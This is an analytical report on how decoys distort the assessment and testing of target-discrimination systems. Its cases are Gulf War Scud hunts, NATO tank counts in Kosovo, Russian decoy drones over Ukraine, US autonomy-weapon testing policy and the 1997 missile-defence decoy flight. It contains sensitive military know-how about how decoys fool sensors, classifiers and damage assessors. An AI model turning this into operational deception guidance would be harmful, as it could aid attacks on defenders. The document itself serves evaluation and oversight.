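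Aircrews also often failed to find real launchers. Crews on patrol saw 42 missile launches but located the launcher well enough to attack it in only eight cases. Camouflage was only part of the reason, since more than 80% of launches took place at night and the launchers left quickly. In a trial in late 1990, American crews flying at night could hardly find a real Scud launcher even though they had been given its exact position. The trial used no decoys, but it was a better guide to the outcome of the hunt than the pilots' own wartime reports.

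Commanders had one other measure, the number of missiles Iraq fired, which fell from 4.7 a day in the first week to an average of 1.5 a day for the rest of the war. Even if the patrols destroyed nothing, they may well have forced Iraqi crews to spend more time hiding. But the lull probably made the claims of destroyed launchers easier to believe during the war. Launches increased again near the end, and analysts worked out the full extent of the decoy programme only months later.

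### Counting tanks in Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999. Yugoslav forces in Kosovo dispersed, hid their armour under trees and among houses, and put out decoys. Many soldiers travelled in civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade pilots to attack. After the war, estimates of the equipment NATO had hit or destroyed differed by a factor of nine for tanks and more than 20 for artillery.

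| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared stocks during 1999 | 10 | 20 | 14 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The Pentagon did not specify on its slide whether its figures meant vehicles destroyed, damaged or only attacked. NATO counted "successful strikes", which included damage. Newsweek took its figures from a draft report by a team that had searched Kosovo on the ground for wrecks. The last row comes from Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms control agreement.

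NATO's assessors accepted a pilot's report of a hit only if a second source supported it, such as cockpit video, a forward air controller, later photographs or an inspection of the site. Rebecca Grant, who had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, defends this method in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000). She points out that the assessors rejected nearly half of the pilots' reports and that close to half of the strikes they accepted had three or more sources.

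These rules required stronger evidence that a strike had happened than of what it had hit. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, defines a successful strike as one in which an aircraft delivered its weapon on "what appeared to be a valid target". A strike on a good decoy meets that definition. A second source helps only if it can reveal the first one's error. A person who walks up to the object can see that it is a decoy, but a second video taken from the air may not show this.

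The tank figures are the best documented. NATO investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, and The Independent gave the breakdown: 26 wrecks confirmed on site, 67 strikes supported by several sources, 19 duplicate reports, 60 strikes that nobody could confirm, and nine strikes on decoys. According to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), the 26 wrecks were 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, so Newsweek's count of 14 tanks probably came from the same wrecks. The two sides disagreed about the 67 strikes supported by several sources.

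NATO said that the Yugoslavs had removed damaged vehicles. Grant writes that they had about a hundred heavy transporters and ten days to withdraw, and that the survey team did not start work until early July. *Disjointed War* disputes this, saying that the Yugoslavs had few such transporters, that the team found no drag marks, and that an army under constant air attack had little reason to risk recovering scrap. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine defending Newsweek says that the assessors could make a case for only 77 tank kills, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 multiple hits as separate ones.

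Yugoslavia's declared stocks understate its losses, so they support the sceptics less than they seem to. The stocks fell by only nine tanks and one self-propelled gun, but the survey team found 26 wrecks. Yugoslavia must have replaced some vehicles or left some out of its declarations. The stocks also would not reflect damage to vehicles that it repaired.

NATO probably destroyed few tanks beyond the wrecks. This does not show how well the pilots recognised their targets, because a pilot who bombed a real tank without destroying it still identified it correctly. Of the 162 reported strikes, excluding duplicates, nine were on known decoys, so at least 6% were false engagements. If the 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit something other than a tank, the rate would be 43%. If the 67 strikes that rested on other sources did as well, it would be 84%. The highest figure is very unlikely, but a team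 that visited 429 locations could not narrow the range much.

The lower figure counts only the decoys that assessors recognised. Grant mentions that 25 of NATO's 1,102 validated strikes had hit decoys, but any decoy that fooled both the pilot and the assessors would have been recorded as a tank, a personnel carrier or a gun.

A pilot who attacks a decoy has not necessarily been fooled. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) explains that pilots often bombed objects without worrying much about whether they were real, because targets were scarce and bombs were plentiful. They preferred to waste a few bombs rather than let a real vehicle escape. The number of decoys hit therefore reflects how little certainty pilots required before attacking, as well as how well they could tell decoys from real vehicles.

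Haun flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, and in 2010 he went back to six of the places he had bombed. Where he had seen the target himself, witnesses confirmed his reports. At the sixth he had relied on indirect clues. On 11 May 1999 a surveillance drone had spotted 20 military vehicles moving into a large building, and pilots who attacked it reported explosions and an odd yellowish-green smoke. The next day Haun found a long metal barn in another village. Heavy vehicle tracks ran to it from freshly dug military positions, and intelligence had reported tanks in the area. He got permission to attack, and the barn burned with smoke of the same colour.

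For more than ten years Haun counted this as a success, until the owner's family told him that the tanks had left the day before and that the family had then moved a tractor, a car and 60 sheep into the barn. Two family members were in the adjoining house when the first bomb hit. Nobody had tried to deceive Haun. His clues were genuine but out of date, and the smoke, which the family could not explain, seemed to confirm the hit. An automated discriminator that infers hidden vehicles from tracks could make the same error, and an assessor who looked only at photographs of the burned barn could easily mistake it for a correct identification.

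### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range Shahed drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets. It launches cheaper drones, called Gerbera and Parodiya, alongside them. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, explains that both carry a radar lens, which makes their echo so similar to a Shahed's that air defences treat them as a threat. This deception works against a defender, who has to decide within minutes which drones to shoot at.

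British officials estimated that up to 60% of the drones Russia launched in November 2024 may have been decoys, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Later estimates were lower. Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones* put the share at about 40% in October 2025, and the Konrad Adenauer Foundation put it at 35% in April 2026. For December 2025, *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) classed 3,065 of 5,131 drones as strike drones, which leaves 40% as decoys, while the Konrad Adenauer Foundation gave 38% using the same total.

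The December figures show how decoys can distort a success rate. Ukraine stopped all but 987 of the 5,131 drones, or 81%. Its success rate against the 3,065 strike drones could have been anywhere from 68%, if all 987 were armed, to 100%, if all were decoys.

Official figures for late November 2026 also count decoys together with armed drones. In the week from 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91% of all other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reported that the second group combines ordinary Shaheds with Gerberas and Parodiyas. Jets made up nearly 60% of the launches, so if none of the jets was a decoy, decoys made up at most about 41%. The slower drones are probably easier to shoot down, but some of those stopped would have done little damage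 anyway.

Decoys are attractive because they are cheap. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed attack drone at $50,000 to $70,000. Maurin says only that the decoys cost less than $10,000, and puts a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Suppose a raid includes 40 decoys at $2,500 each, and the defenders shoot down each one with a single shot. If they use $1 million missiles, they spend $40 million to destroy $100,000 worth of decoys. If they use Ukraine's Sting interceptor drones, which cost about $2,500 each, they spend about $100,000, the same as Russia.

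As interceptors become cheaper, crews have less reason to hold fire on a suspected decoy. If they shoot at everything, their record contains many attacks on decoys but doesn't show whether they or their software could have told which drones were decoys. An evaluator would also need to know how they had classified each drone before they fired.

Decoy drones are also becoming harder to distinguish from armed ones. In June, LB.ua (2026) described the Gerbera as mainly a decoy that could also scout or attack with a warhead of up to 2.5 kilograms. By November, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia had a version called the Gerbera-2 with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). If the new version looks like the old one on radar, software that learned to ignore Gerberas would let an armed drone through.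 Testers would have to label each drone by what it carried, which they can often learn only from the wreckage.

The mix of drones changes quickly too. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) reports that Russia had used its jet-powered models only sporadically until the summer. By November they made up about 44% of the 6,421 drones launched, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). If defenders had measured an error rate in the spring, it would have applied to a different mix of drones from the one they faced in the autumn.

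Both armies put out dummy launchers, and Russia has painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Satellite photographs can show the paint, but finding out whether it diverted any attacks would require the attacker's records of what each weapon was aimed at.

Maurin thinks that armies should now aim deception at the whole automated chain of sensors, classifiers and decisions as well as at enemy commanders. He fought at Pokrovsk, and he has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. He acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". His hypotheses are that an unfamiliar false signal may work the first time a classifier processes it, and that software trained on confirmed examples will learn to reject it.

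Maurin did observe the deception of people. In January 2025 his unit did not know whether Russian troops had taken a trench. He pretended over the radio to be inside it and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person come out of a bunker and search the trench. The camera let his unit check separately that the trick had worked. But this was a single success, and he did not report how many such calls had failed.

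A similar measurement for an AI-guided drone would require more than its hit rate. Welsch reports that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 can keep following its target after it loses contact with its operator. Doing this well shows that a drone can track an object, but not that it can tell a launcher from a decoy. To measure that, testers would need to know which objects in the drone's view were real targets, which were decoys, and how the software scored each one. Deceptions aimed at software may also differ from those used in these wars, because an opponent can compute patterns that exploit a particular classifier.

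### When damage assessment falls for the same decoy

In Iraq and Kosovo, people judged whether attacks had succeeded partly from the same kind of images that had led to the attacks. Suppose, for example, that a weapon attacks 60 real launchers in each of two campaigns. It also attacks ten decoys in the first campaign, where the decoys are poor, and 40 in the second, where they are good. Assessors review video of every attack and correctly confirm 90% of the launchers in both campaigns, but they also mistake 20% of the poor decoys and 80% of the good ones for launchers.

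| | Poor decoys | Good decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Total attacks | 70 | 100 |
| Launchers confirmed as launchers | 54 | 54 |
| Decoys accepted as launchers | 2 | 32 |
| Recorded success rate | 80% | 86% |
| True share of attacks on launchers | 86% | 60% |

With the better decoys, the weapon performs worse but its recorded success rate rises. A second reviewer watching the same video would probably accept most of the same 32 decoys as launchers. An inspector who visited each site and mistook only 5% of the decoys for launchers would accept two.

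These errors can also pass into the software. If developers train the next version on combat images that assessors have labelled, good decoys will enter the training data as launchers, and the new version will be more confident about attacking them. Maurin expects software to learn to reject a known decoy, but that depends on somebody first identifying the decoy correctly.

To correct the record, someone has to identify the objects by a method that the decoys cannot defeat, usually physical inspection, serial numbers, wreckage or the opponent's own documents. Inspectors have to arrive before anyone moves the object, which the team in Kosovo could not do. Ideally, inspectors should not know how the discriminator classified the object or what the pilot reported, since Haun's experience with the smoke shows how easily people can mistake an expected result for proof.

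Inspectors also need to check objects that the weapon did not attack, because strike records omit camouflaged launchers that aircrews flew past without noticing. In an area with 1,000 objects, inspectors could identify 100 chosen at random and compare the results with the discriminator's decisions. But if only 20 of the objects were launchers, the sample would contain about two, far too few to estimate the miss rate. Inspectors would then need a much larger sample or a separate list of where the launchers had been. Inspecting only the sites that are easy to reach may also bias the result. For example, unexploded bombs kept Haun away from the areas where the Yugoslavs had placed many of their decoys.

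Some objects will still be unidentified. Leaving them out would hide the uncertainty, so the result should be a range, like the one for tank strikes in Kosovo. The developers also have to save the discriminator's score, the sensor data and the software version for every object, including those it rejected. Otherwise investigators may learn that an attack hit a decoy but not whether the software mistook it for a target or an operator chose to fire anyway.

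How feasible it is to check what a target really was depends mainly on who controls the ground. Ukraine can examine the drones that fall on its own territory, so air defence is a better source of combat evidence than strikes behind enemy lines. UN inspectors could examine Iraq's launchers only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. On a test range, the testers know what every object is because they put it there, but they also choose which decoys the discriminator will face.

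## How armed forces test weapons that choose targets

How much a range test reveals about deception depends on which decoys the testers use and how much freedom they give the people playing the enemy. The United States has published its rules for weapons that choose targets and much of its advice for testing them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense sets its rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 text, which predates the policy changes of 2026, requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to go through verification, validation and realistic testing. Verification checks that engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks that the weapon suits its job. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures",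 so the standard covers deception by an opponent who learns. Someone must still judge which countermeasures are practicable for an opponent, and analysts understood the extent of Iraq's decoy programme in the 1991 war only after it ended.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must confirm that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must then confirm that the tests assessed performance under those conditions, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.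 The reprogramming requirement is sensible because testers cannot foresee every decoy.

A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" take it outside the earlier approval. How much this rule helps depends on the wording of that approval. If the approval covers "decoys" in general, a better decoy would not require a new review, whereas if it lists three types of decoy, a fourth might.

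Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review. One exempt group is operator-supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by missiles, drones and other equipment. These defences may well face more decoys than any other autonomous weapon, judging by the Gerbera drones over Ukraine. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

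The directive's glossary defines a "failure" as a loss of intended function and lists decoys among the possible causes, along with jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and "other enemy countermeasures". It does not mention decoys in its definition of an "unintended engagement", which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. An attack on a decoy seems to fit that definition, since a commander who sends a weapon to destroy launchers presumably does not intend to destroy an inflatable one. But a programme office could argue that the commander intended to attack anything that matched the description of a launcher.

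This ambiguity matters because the directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An office that didn't count decoys could report very few unintended engagements for a weapon that fired most of its missiles at decoys. Only a failure to meet mission objectives would then prevent approval. A weapon that holds its fire because it doesn't recognise a launcher has also failed, but this is not an unintended engagement, because the weapon has used no force.

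The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without setting any. The Department of Defense published two guidebooks for testers in 2025, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September. They describe methods but set no pass mark, and leave each programme to write down how much risk it will accept. That is defensible, since the same advice has to serve submarines and aircraft, but it means an outsider who learns that a weapon was "tested in accordance with the directive" cannot tell from that how often it errs.

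Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It sets no single error rate, which would be hard to do for military AI ranging from office software to weapons. It relies more on a senior officer for responsible AI in each defence organisation and on project teams, which assess ethical risks and send riskier projects further up for approval. The American directive is narrower and lists the changes that require a new review, which gives officials a clearer reason to reassess a system when the enemy's decoys improve.

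### From the requirement to the laboratory

Testing begins with a written requirement that defines what later tests will count as an error. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. A rule against touching any object would also forbid it to grasp the tool, while a rule against touching listed objects would not cover a new object placed on the bench. Similarly, a requirement to reject listed decoys would not cover new ones, which an opponent will be trying to build. But without a list, the requirement would be untestable. A reasonable compromise is to group decoys by what they imitate, such as shape, heat or radar echo, and to specify several examples of each.

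A requirement can also reward the wrong behaviour. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes developers who are rewarded when their chemical-attack detector detects attacks, so they build one that raises too many false alarms. Developers rewarded for the number of launchers their discriminator finds would likewise build one that attacks decoys.

A single score that combines missed targets and wrong flags does not show which error is larger. The F1 score, a common measure, gives equal weight to the share of targets found and the share of flags that are correct. A discriminator that finds 60% of launchers with 5% of its flags wrong has an F1 score of 0.74, the same as one that finds 95% of launchers with 40% of its flags wrong.

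Developers then test the software on images they did not use in training, typically 10% to 30% of their data. Government testers may keep a further set to themselves. This is the cheapest way to learn whether a discriminator can tell known decoys from launchers at new angles and distances. But the test images usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they will not include an inflatable launcher if the photographers never came across one. If the photographers took a thousand pictures of a single inflatable, a random split puts some in both the training and test sets, and the software can pass by memorizing that inflatable. Testers can make the test harder by keeping every picture of one type of decoy out of training, which at least imitates the arrival of a new type.

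Developers who have too few pictures of decoys often generate synthetic ones. The software may then learn quirks of the synthetic images, such as overly clean edges, and fail on real decoys. The guidebook recommends comparing the statistical properties of real and synthetic images, and checking during training whether the software performs differently on the two.

### Searching for failures

Average performance over thousands of images reveals little about the worst case, which an opponent will look for. Aircraft testers can measure performance at a few speeds and estimate the rest, because they know from physics that behaviour changes smoothly except at known places, such as near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a trained classifier will change its answer. A tiny difference in the image may change it, and failures may be scattered among ordinary conditions instead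 of lying at the extremes. The Department of Defense therefore warns in the AI guidebook that standard test designs, which try well-spaced points and assume smooth behaviour between them, tend to overestimate how predictable such a system is.

Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. Light, rain, vegetation, traffic and enemy action all vary at once, and twelve such factors with six settings each make about 2.2 billion combinations. Testers use "coverage" to mean the range of conditions in which they understand how a system behaves. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US government by the Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that random sampling would not solve this problem, because drawing a representative sample requires knowing the operational profile, which is how often each situation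 occurs in use. The researchers thought this profile would probably be unknown even without an adversary, so they wanted testers to search for problems instead.

Testers can use boundary search, in which a program looks for the point where the software's answer changes. Suppose a simulated launcher scores 0.9 when a net hides 40% of it and 0.3 when the net hides 60%, and the threshold for an attack is 0.8. The program tries 50%, keeps the half of the gap in which the score crosses the threshold, and repeats. After five steps it has located the crossing to within one percentage point. Testers can then hold their live trials near that point, where the outcome is in doubt. However, the search finds only one crossing. If the score also drops far below 0.8 at 15% cover with one particular net pattern, a search that started between 40% and 60% will miss it.

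In adversarial testing, a red team searches for ways to deceive the discriminator, or software plays the enemy and uses the result of each attempt to plan the next. The software needs a simulation because testers cannot rebuild a physical decoy thousands of times, and some of the failures it finds will be faults in the simulation. A failure that testers can reproduce with a real object is strong evidence of a weakness, but finding no failure is much weaker evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on the red team's time, skill and knowledge of the discriminator, so the test report should state them. The red team's assumptions about the enemy may also be wrong. Engineers might spend months on digital patterns and overlook a simple deception, such as moving the tanks out of a barn overnight.

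The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends using cheap tests to discard conditions in which the system is certain to fail or easily succeeds, so that expensive live trials go to the doubtful ones. This saves money, but it leaves only the cheap tests as evidence that the system succeeds in the "easy" conditions, so a few live trials there would be worthwhile. The success rate in the live trials is also not an estimate of the success rate in use, because the testers deliberately picked hard cases.

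### From simulation to an opposing force

Simulation can test the software over a whole engagement rather than on a single picture. A simulated drone approaches an object, views it from changing angles and may circle back, so testers can check whether software that mistakes a dummy for a launcher at three kilometres identifies it correctly at one kilometre. They can repeat this thousands of times with different decoys, but they cannot discover the effect of anything the programmers left out of the simulation.

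Mixed trials combine what the military calls "live" elements (real equipment), "virtual" elements (simulated equipment with real operators) and "constructive" elements (simulated equipment with simulated operators). For example, a real drone might circle over an empty field while a computer sends the drone's software images of 200 simulated decoys, more than the army owns. Such a trial can show whether the software and its operator keep up. But if the computer inserts the images after the camera, the trial does not test the camera, where glare or vibration may make a decoy convincing.

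In live developmental tests, engineers place real objects on a closed range and control what the weapon encounters. They can learn whether a heated dummy looks warm to the weapon's sensor from three kilometres away. If the weapon mistakes the dummy for a target, they can repeat the pass with the heater off to find out whether the heat or the outline caused the error. They learn little about what an opponent would choose to do, because they set up every encounter themselves.

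In operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon during an exercise while other troops play the enemy. These users may trust a flag that an engineer would question. If the opposing force may move its decoys after seeing which ones drew an attack, rather than follow a script that fixes their positions, the test can also show how the weapon copes with an adaptive opponent. Even then, the opposing force has limited time and only the decoys its own side can supply. The autonomy guidebook describes an underlying trade-off in which methods that examine many circumstances lose accuracy, while the most accurate tests are too slow and expensive to examine many.

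### Fifty combinations

Suppose a discriminator uses a camera, an infrared sensor and radar to find five types of target: launchers, tanks, self-propelled guns, air-defence radars and command vehicles. The opponent has five deception methods: dummy vehicles, camouflage nets, false heat sources, disguise as civilian lorries, and a device that sends false radar echoes. The testers want results in clear weather and in fog, so they must test 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 combinations.

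Testers also need ten combinations without deception to measure how much difference it makes, and civilian vehicles on the range to measure false engagements. An opponent could use two deception methods at once, and testing all ten possible pairs would raise the 50 combinations to 150.

The range has convincing stand-ins, known as surrogates, for only three of the five target types, which leaves 30 combinations. Intelligence officers learned of the radar device secretly and will not let testers use it in the open, where the opponent might detect it, so 24 combinations remain. The range is free for 12 days, and each combination takes a day to set up and run. The testers therefore try each of the 12 available pairings of target and method once. They cannot control the weather, so nine trials take place in clear weather and three in fog.

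| Relation to the live trials | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Tried live | 12 |
| Same target type and method tried live, but in the other weather | 12 |
| Target type or deception method never tried live | 26 |

A day's passes may expose a gross weakness, though they will rarely be enough to establish a low error rate.

These figures are invented, but the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described real shortages of test equipment in its *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal year 2024. The office wanted more movable vehicle shells to represent enemy air defences, with the right reflectivity, coatings and camouflage netting. No American range had enough stand-ins for the radar, GPS and data-link jammers of a major opponent. The Navy was testing torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones, so a torpedo could do well in those tests without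 meeting the deception it would face in war.

Safety precautions take up range time and rule out some trials. The Navy is not allowed to fly target missiles straight at a crewed ship, so it uses a retired destroyer under remote control. Aviation rules sometimes prevent testers from jamming or spoofing GPS on several ranges at once. Before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team did an extra hazard analysis after the mandatory safety reviews. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

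The need for secrecy makes testing harder. An opponent who observes a trial may learn which decoys the weapon can recognise. Testers may also lack permission to use what their own intelligence services know, and networks that handle several levels of classification add cost and complexity. Even on a test range, testers do not always know exactly what happened. DOT&E found that the quality of aircraft position records varied between ranges, which made it hard to reconstruct events.

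### When a simulation can replace a live trial

For the other 38 combinations, the evidence has to come from simulation. Its value depends on whether simulated decoys affect the software as real ones do. A simulated image that looks realistic to a person may still affect the software differently from a real decoy, because a classifier can respond to details that people do not notice.

According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, a realistic simulation should run the weapon's actual software with the right timing and realistic sensor data, and include the random variation found in real sensors and weather. The government can run such a simulation only if it has bought the rights to the developer's software. The autonomy guidebook recommends that the government also own the simulation, so that the developer does not control the test.

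Testers then have to compare the simulation with live results, including how much the results vary, because the averages can match even when the weapon makes far more mistakes on the range. Suppose dummy launchers score an average of 0.6 both in the simulation and on the range, and the weapon attacks anything that scores 0.8 or higher. In the simulation the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the threshold is four standard deviations above the average and the weapon attacks almost no dummies. On the range the standard deviation is 0.2, so the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the weapon attacks about 16% of the dummies.

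Testers should check a simulation by having it predict new trials, because they can easily adjust it to reproduce past ones. They could tune it on the live trials with dummies, nets and disguised vehicles, record its predictions for false heat sources, and only then look at the results of the trials with those sources. If the predictions are wrong, the testers have little reason to trust the simulation on the secret radar device. If they are right, the case for trusting it is stronger but not conclusive, since heat and radar echoes involve different sensors.

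Some of the 38 combinations require more trust in the simulation than others. Twelve differ from a live trial only in the weather, so the simulation mainly has to model the effect of fog correctly, and the three live trials in fog provide a limited check. Twenty others involve the two target types that the range could not represent, so the simulation depends on what intelligence agencies know about those vehicles. DOT&E warned that opponents were developing new threats faster than the Pentagon could build detailed models of them. The last six combine the radar device with target types that the range has. Simulation has an advantage here because engineers can measure a copy of the device indoors and enter its signal into the simulation without exposing it.

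Under Pentagon policy, officials accredit a simulation for a specific use. A simulation that correctly predicts whether a drone can follow a moving vehicle would still need separate accreditation for predicting whether a camouflage net will fool the drone.

### Approval by task and testing after fielding

The Department of Defense also recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for one task at a time. Given the results above, they might approve attacks on three target types in clear weather and withhold approval for fog and for the two types never tried live. The opponent could then move in fog, but the weapon would be idle rather than attacking the wrong objects.

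Research on a different military technology supports such narrow approvals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices that might apply to AI agents that help direct operations. It concluded that the evidence could not support broad claims about how a whole system behaves, but that narrower claims with stated limits might be possible as methods mature. The study excludes conventional classifiers, which are usually more stable because they do not build up a memory between runs. Its reasoning still applies to classifiers, because a test result holds in the field only as far as the test resembled field conditions.

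Programmes can also quantify risk by plotting failures over time. Suppose a discriminator makes 12 false engagements in its first 100 trials, six in the next 100 and three in the 100 after that. The trend suggests one or two in the following 100. The autonomy guidebook cautions that most such models ignore changes in the environment. If all 300 trials used the same decoys, the curve measures how well the engineers have dealt with those decoys, and a new type could raise the count to 12 or more again.

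Testing has to continue after fielding, partly because many serious failures are too rare to appear earlier. The guidebook recommends constant monitoring and repeated red-team attacks on the fielded system. The real opponent now supplies the decoys for the first time, but investigators still have to find out what each object was. Richard and colleagues suggest attaching expiry conditions to test evidence and making a named person or office responsible for them. For a target discriminator, recovering an unfamiliar decoy would be an obvious expiry condition.

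Engineers might then retrain the software to reject the new decoy. The retrained version differs from the one that passed the earlier trials, and learning one decoy can make a classifier worse at recognising others, so the engineers would have to repeat at least some of those trials before returning the software to use.

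## Missile defence tests against decoys

The United States has been testing discriminators against decoys in space since 1997, and much of the record is public. The tests are part of Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of 44 interceptor rockets in Alaska and California that the Pentagon built to stop a small nuclear attack from a country such as North Korea. The software compares sensor measurements with stored predictions instead of learning from labelled pictures, but its developers, like those of an AI discriminator, face an opponent who chooses the decoys. A false engagement in this setting means hitting a decoy or a piece of debris while the warhead gets through.

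### Sorting points of light

A long-range missile's midcourse phase begins when its last engine stops. For a missile flying from North Korea to the United States, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The warhead coasts through space along with the spent final stage, debris and any decoys. Because space has almost no air, a light balloon decoy travels alongside the heavy warhead, and an attacker can add many such decoys for very little weight. In the atmosphere, air would slow the balloons much more than the warhead and reveal them as decoys.

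The interceptor releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys the warhead by hitting it. Radars on the ground measure how strongly each object reflects their signal and how the echo changes as the object spins or tumbles. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor measures brightness, which depends on an object's temperature, size and surface. In *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticised the system, Wright (2019) explains that every object looks like a point of light to this sensor until one or two seconds before impact. By then it is too late to switch targets, because even an advanced kill vehicle could move only about 20 metres sideways in the last second, and the objects may be hundreds of metres apart.

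The software therefore has to choose mainly by each object's brightness and how that brightness fluctuates. Engineers give it reference data (predictions of how the warhead and each decoy will look at each moment of the flight), and it searches for the best match. In a war, the attacker would decide what those objects looked like.

If the software cannot sort the objects, the defenders have to shoot at all of them. The American Physical Society expects them to fire four or five interceptors at each object they cannot rule out. At that rate, 44 interceptors would be enough for eight to 11 objects, so a single missile with a dozen convincing balloons could use them all up.

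### The 1997 sensor flight

In June 1997, in Integrated Flight Test 1A, a rocket carried a kill vehicle's sensor past nine objects: a mock warhead, three lightweight replicas and five balloons of three sizes. The flight did not include an intercept attempt. Boeing built the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the discrimination software, which engineers ran on the recorded signals afterwards.

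Boeing and TRW reported in August that the software had distinguished the warhead from the decoys, and they called the sensor's performance "excellent". They also disclosed that the sensor had not cooled properly, that its power supply had produced electrical noise, and that the sensor had often detected objects that were not there. These false detections occurred at more than 200 times the rate Boeing's requirement allowed. The automatic tracking software was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand.

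By then Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had fired in March 1996, was already suing the company. She had told TRW that a planned addition to the software could not extract the features needed to identify objects. She sued under a law that lets private citizens sue for fraud on the government's behalf, and later added the allegation that TRW had misreported the 1997 flight. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), alleged in a letter to the White House in May 2000 that the simplest decoys could defeat the system, and that the contractors and the programme office had hidden this by tampering with data and removing decoys from later tests.

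The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office, investigated TRW's August claim. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) confirmed that TRW had based the claim on about one-third of the signals from the flight. The contractors had not put this in writing until April 1998.

Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when the sensor's temperature was fluctuating and the software would have lost track of the objects. That is a plausible reason to leave them out of a first analysis, but in a real attack the software would have to handle data from the whole flight.

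Schwartz alleged that TRW had excluded the last few seconds because the software had selected a decoy. A team of outside experts said TRW had stopped when objects began to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that several earlier seconds were missing too. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past. In April 1998 the contractors published results for a few more seconds, in which one decoy rose in the software's ranking while the warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether the remaining seconds were usable or what they would have shown.

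An analyst who chooses which data to analyse can get a success by chance. Suppose nine objects look so alike that each is equally likely to rank first in any stretch of the flight. The warhead would rank first in a given stretch 11% of the time. An analyst free to choose among five independent stretches would have a 45% chance of finding at least one in which it ranked first. Nobody has shown that this happened in 1997, but ruling it out would require an analysis of the whole flight.

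After noticing the decoy's rise, TRW also changed the model that generated its reference data, and the software then selected the warhead. Correcting a fault this way is normal engineering, but data from the same flight cannot show that the correction works.

### What the reviewers checked

Two groups had already reviewed the software and largely supported TRW. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon oversee the project, tested the software on simulated warheads and decoys and found that it met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases. However, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a companion report with the same title, notes that Nichols had given the software "perfect knowledge" of how the simulated objects would look.

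A criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the programme office gave five scientists from federally funded research centres two months to do a second review. They wrote their own version of the software's main functions, obtained essentially the same results as TRW, and in January 1999 called the software well designed. But they worked from the same third of the signals, which Boeing and TRW had already processed, and built their reference data from 200 of TRW's 1,000 simulations. Their agreement is good evidence that TRW calculated correctly, but it provides little evidence about the signals TRW left out.

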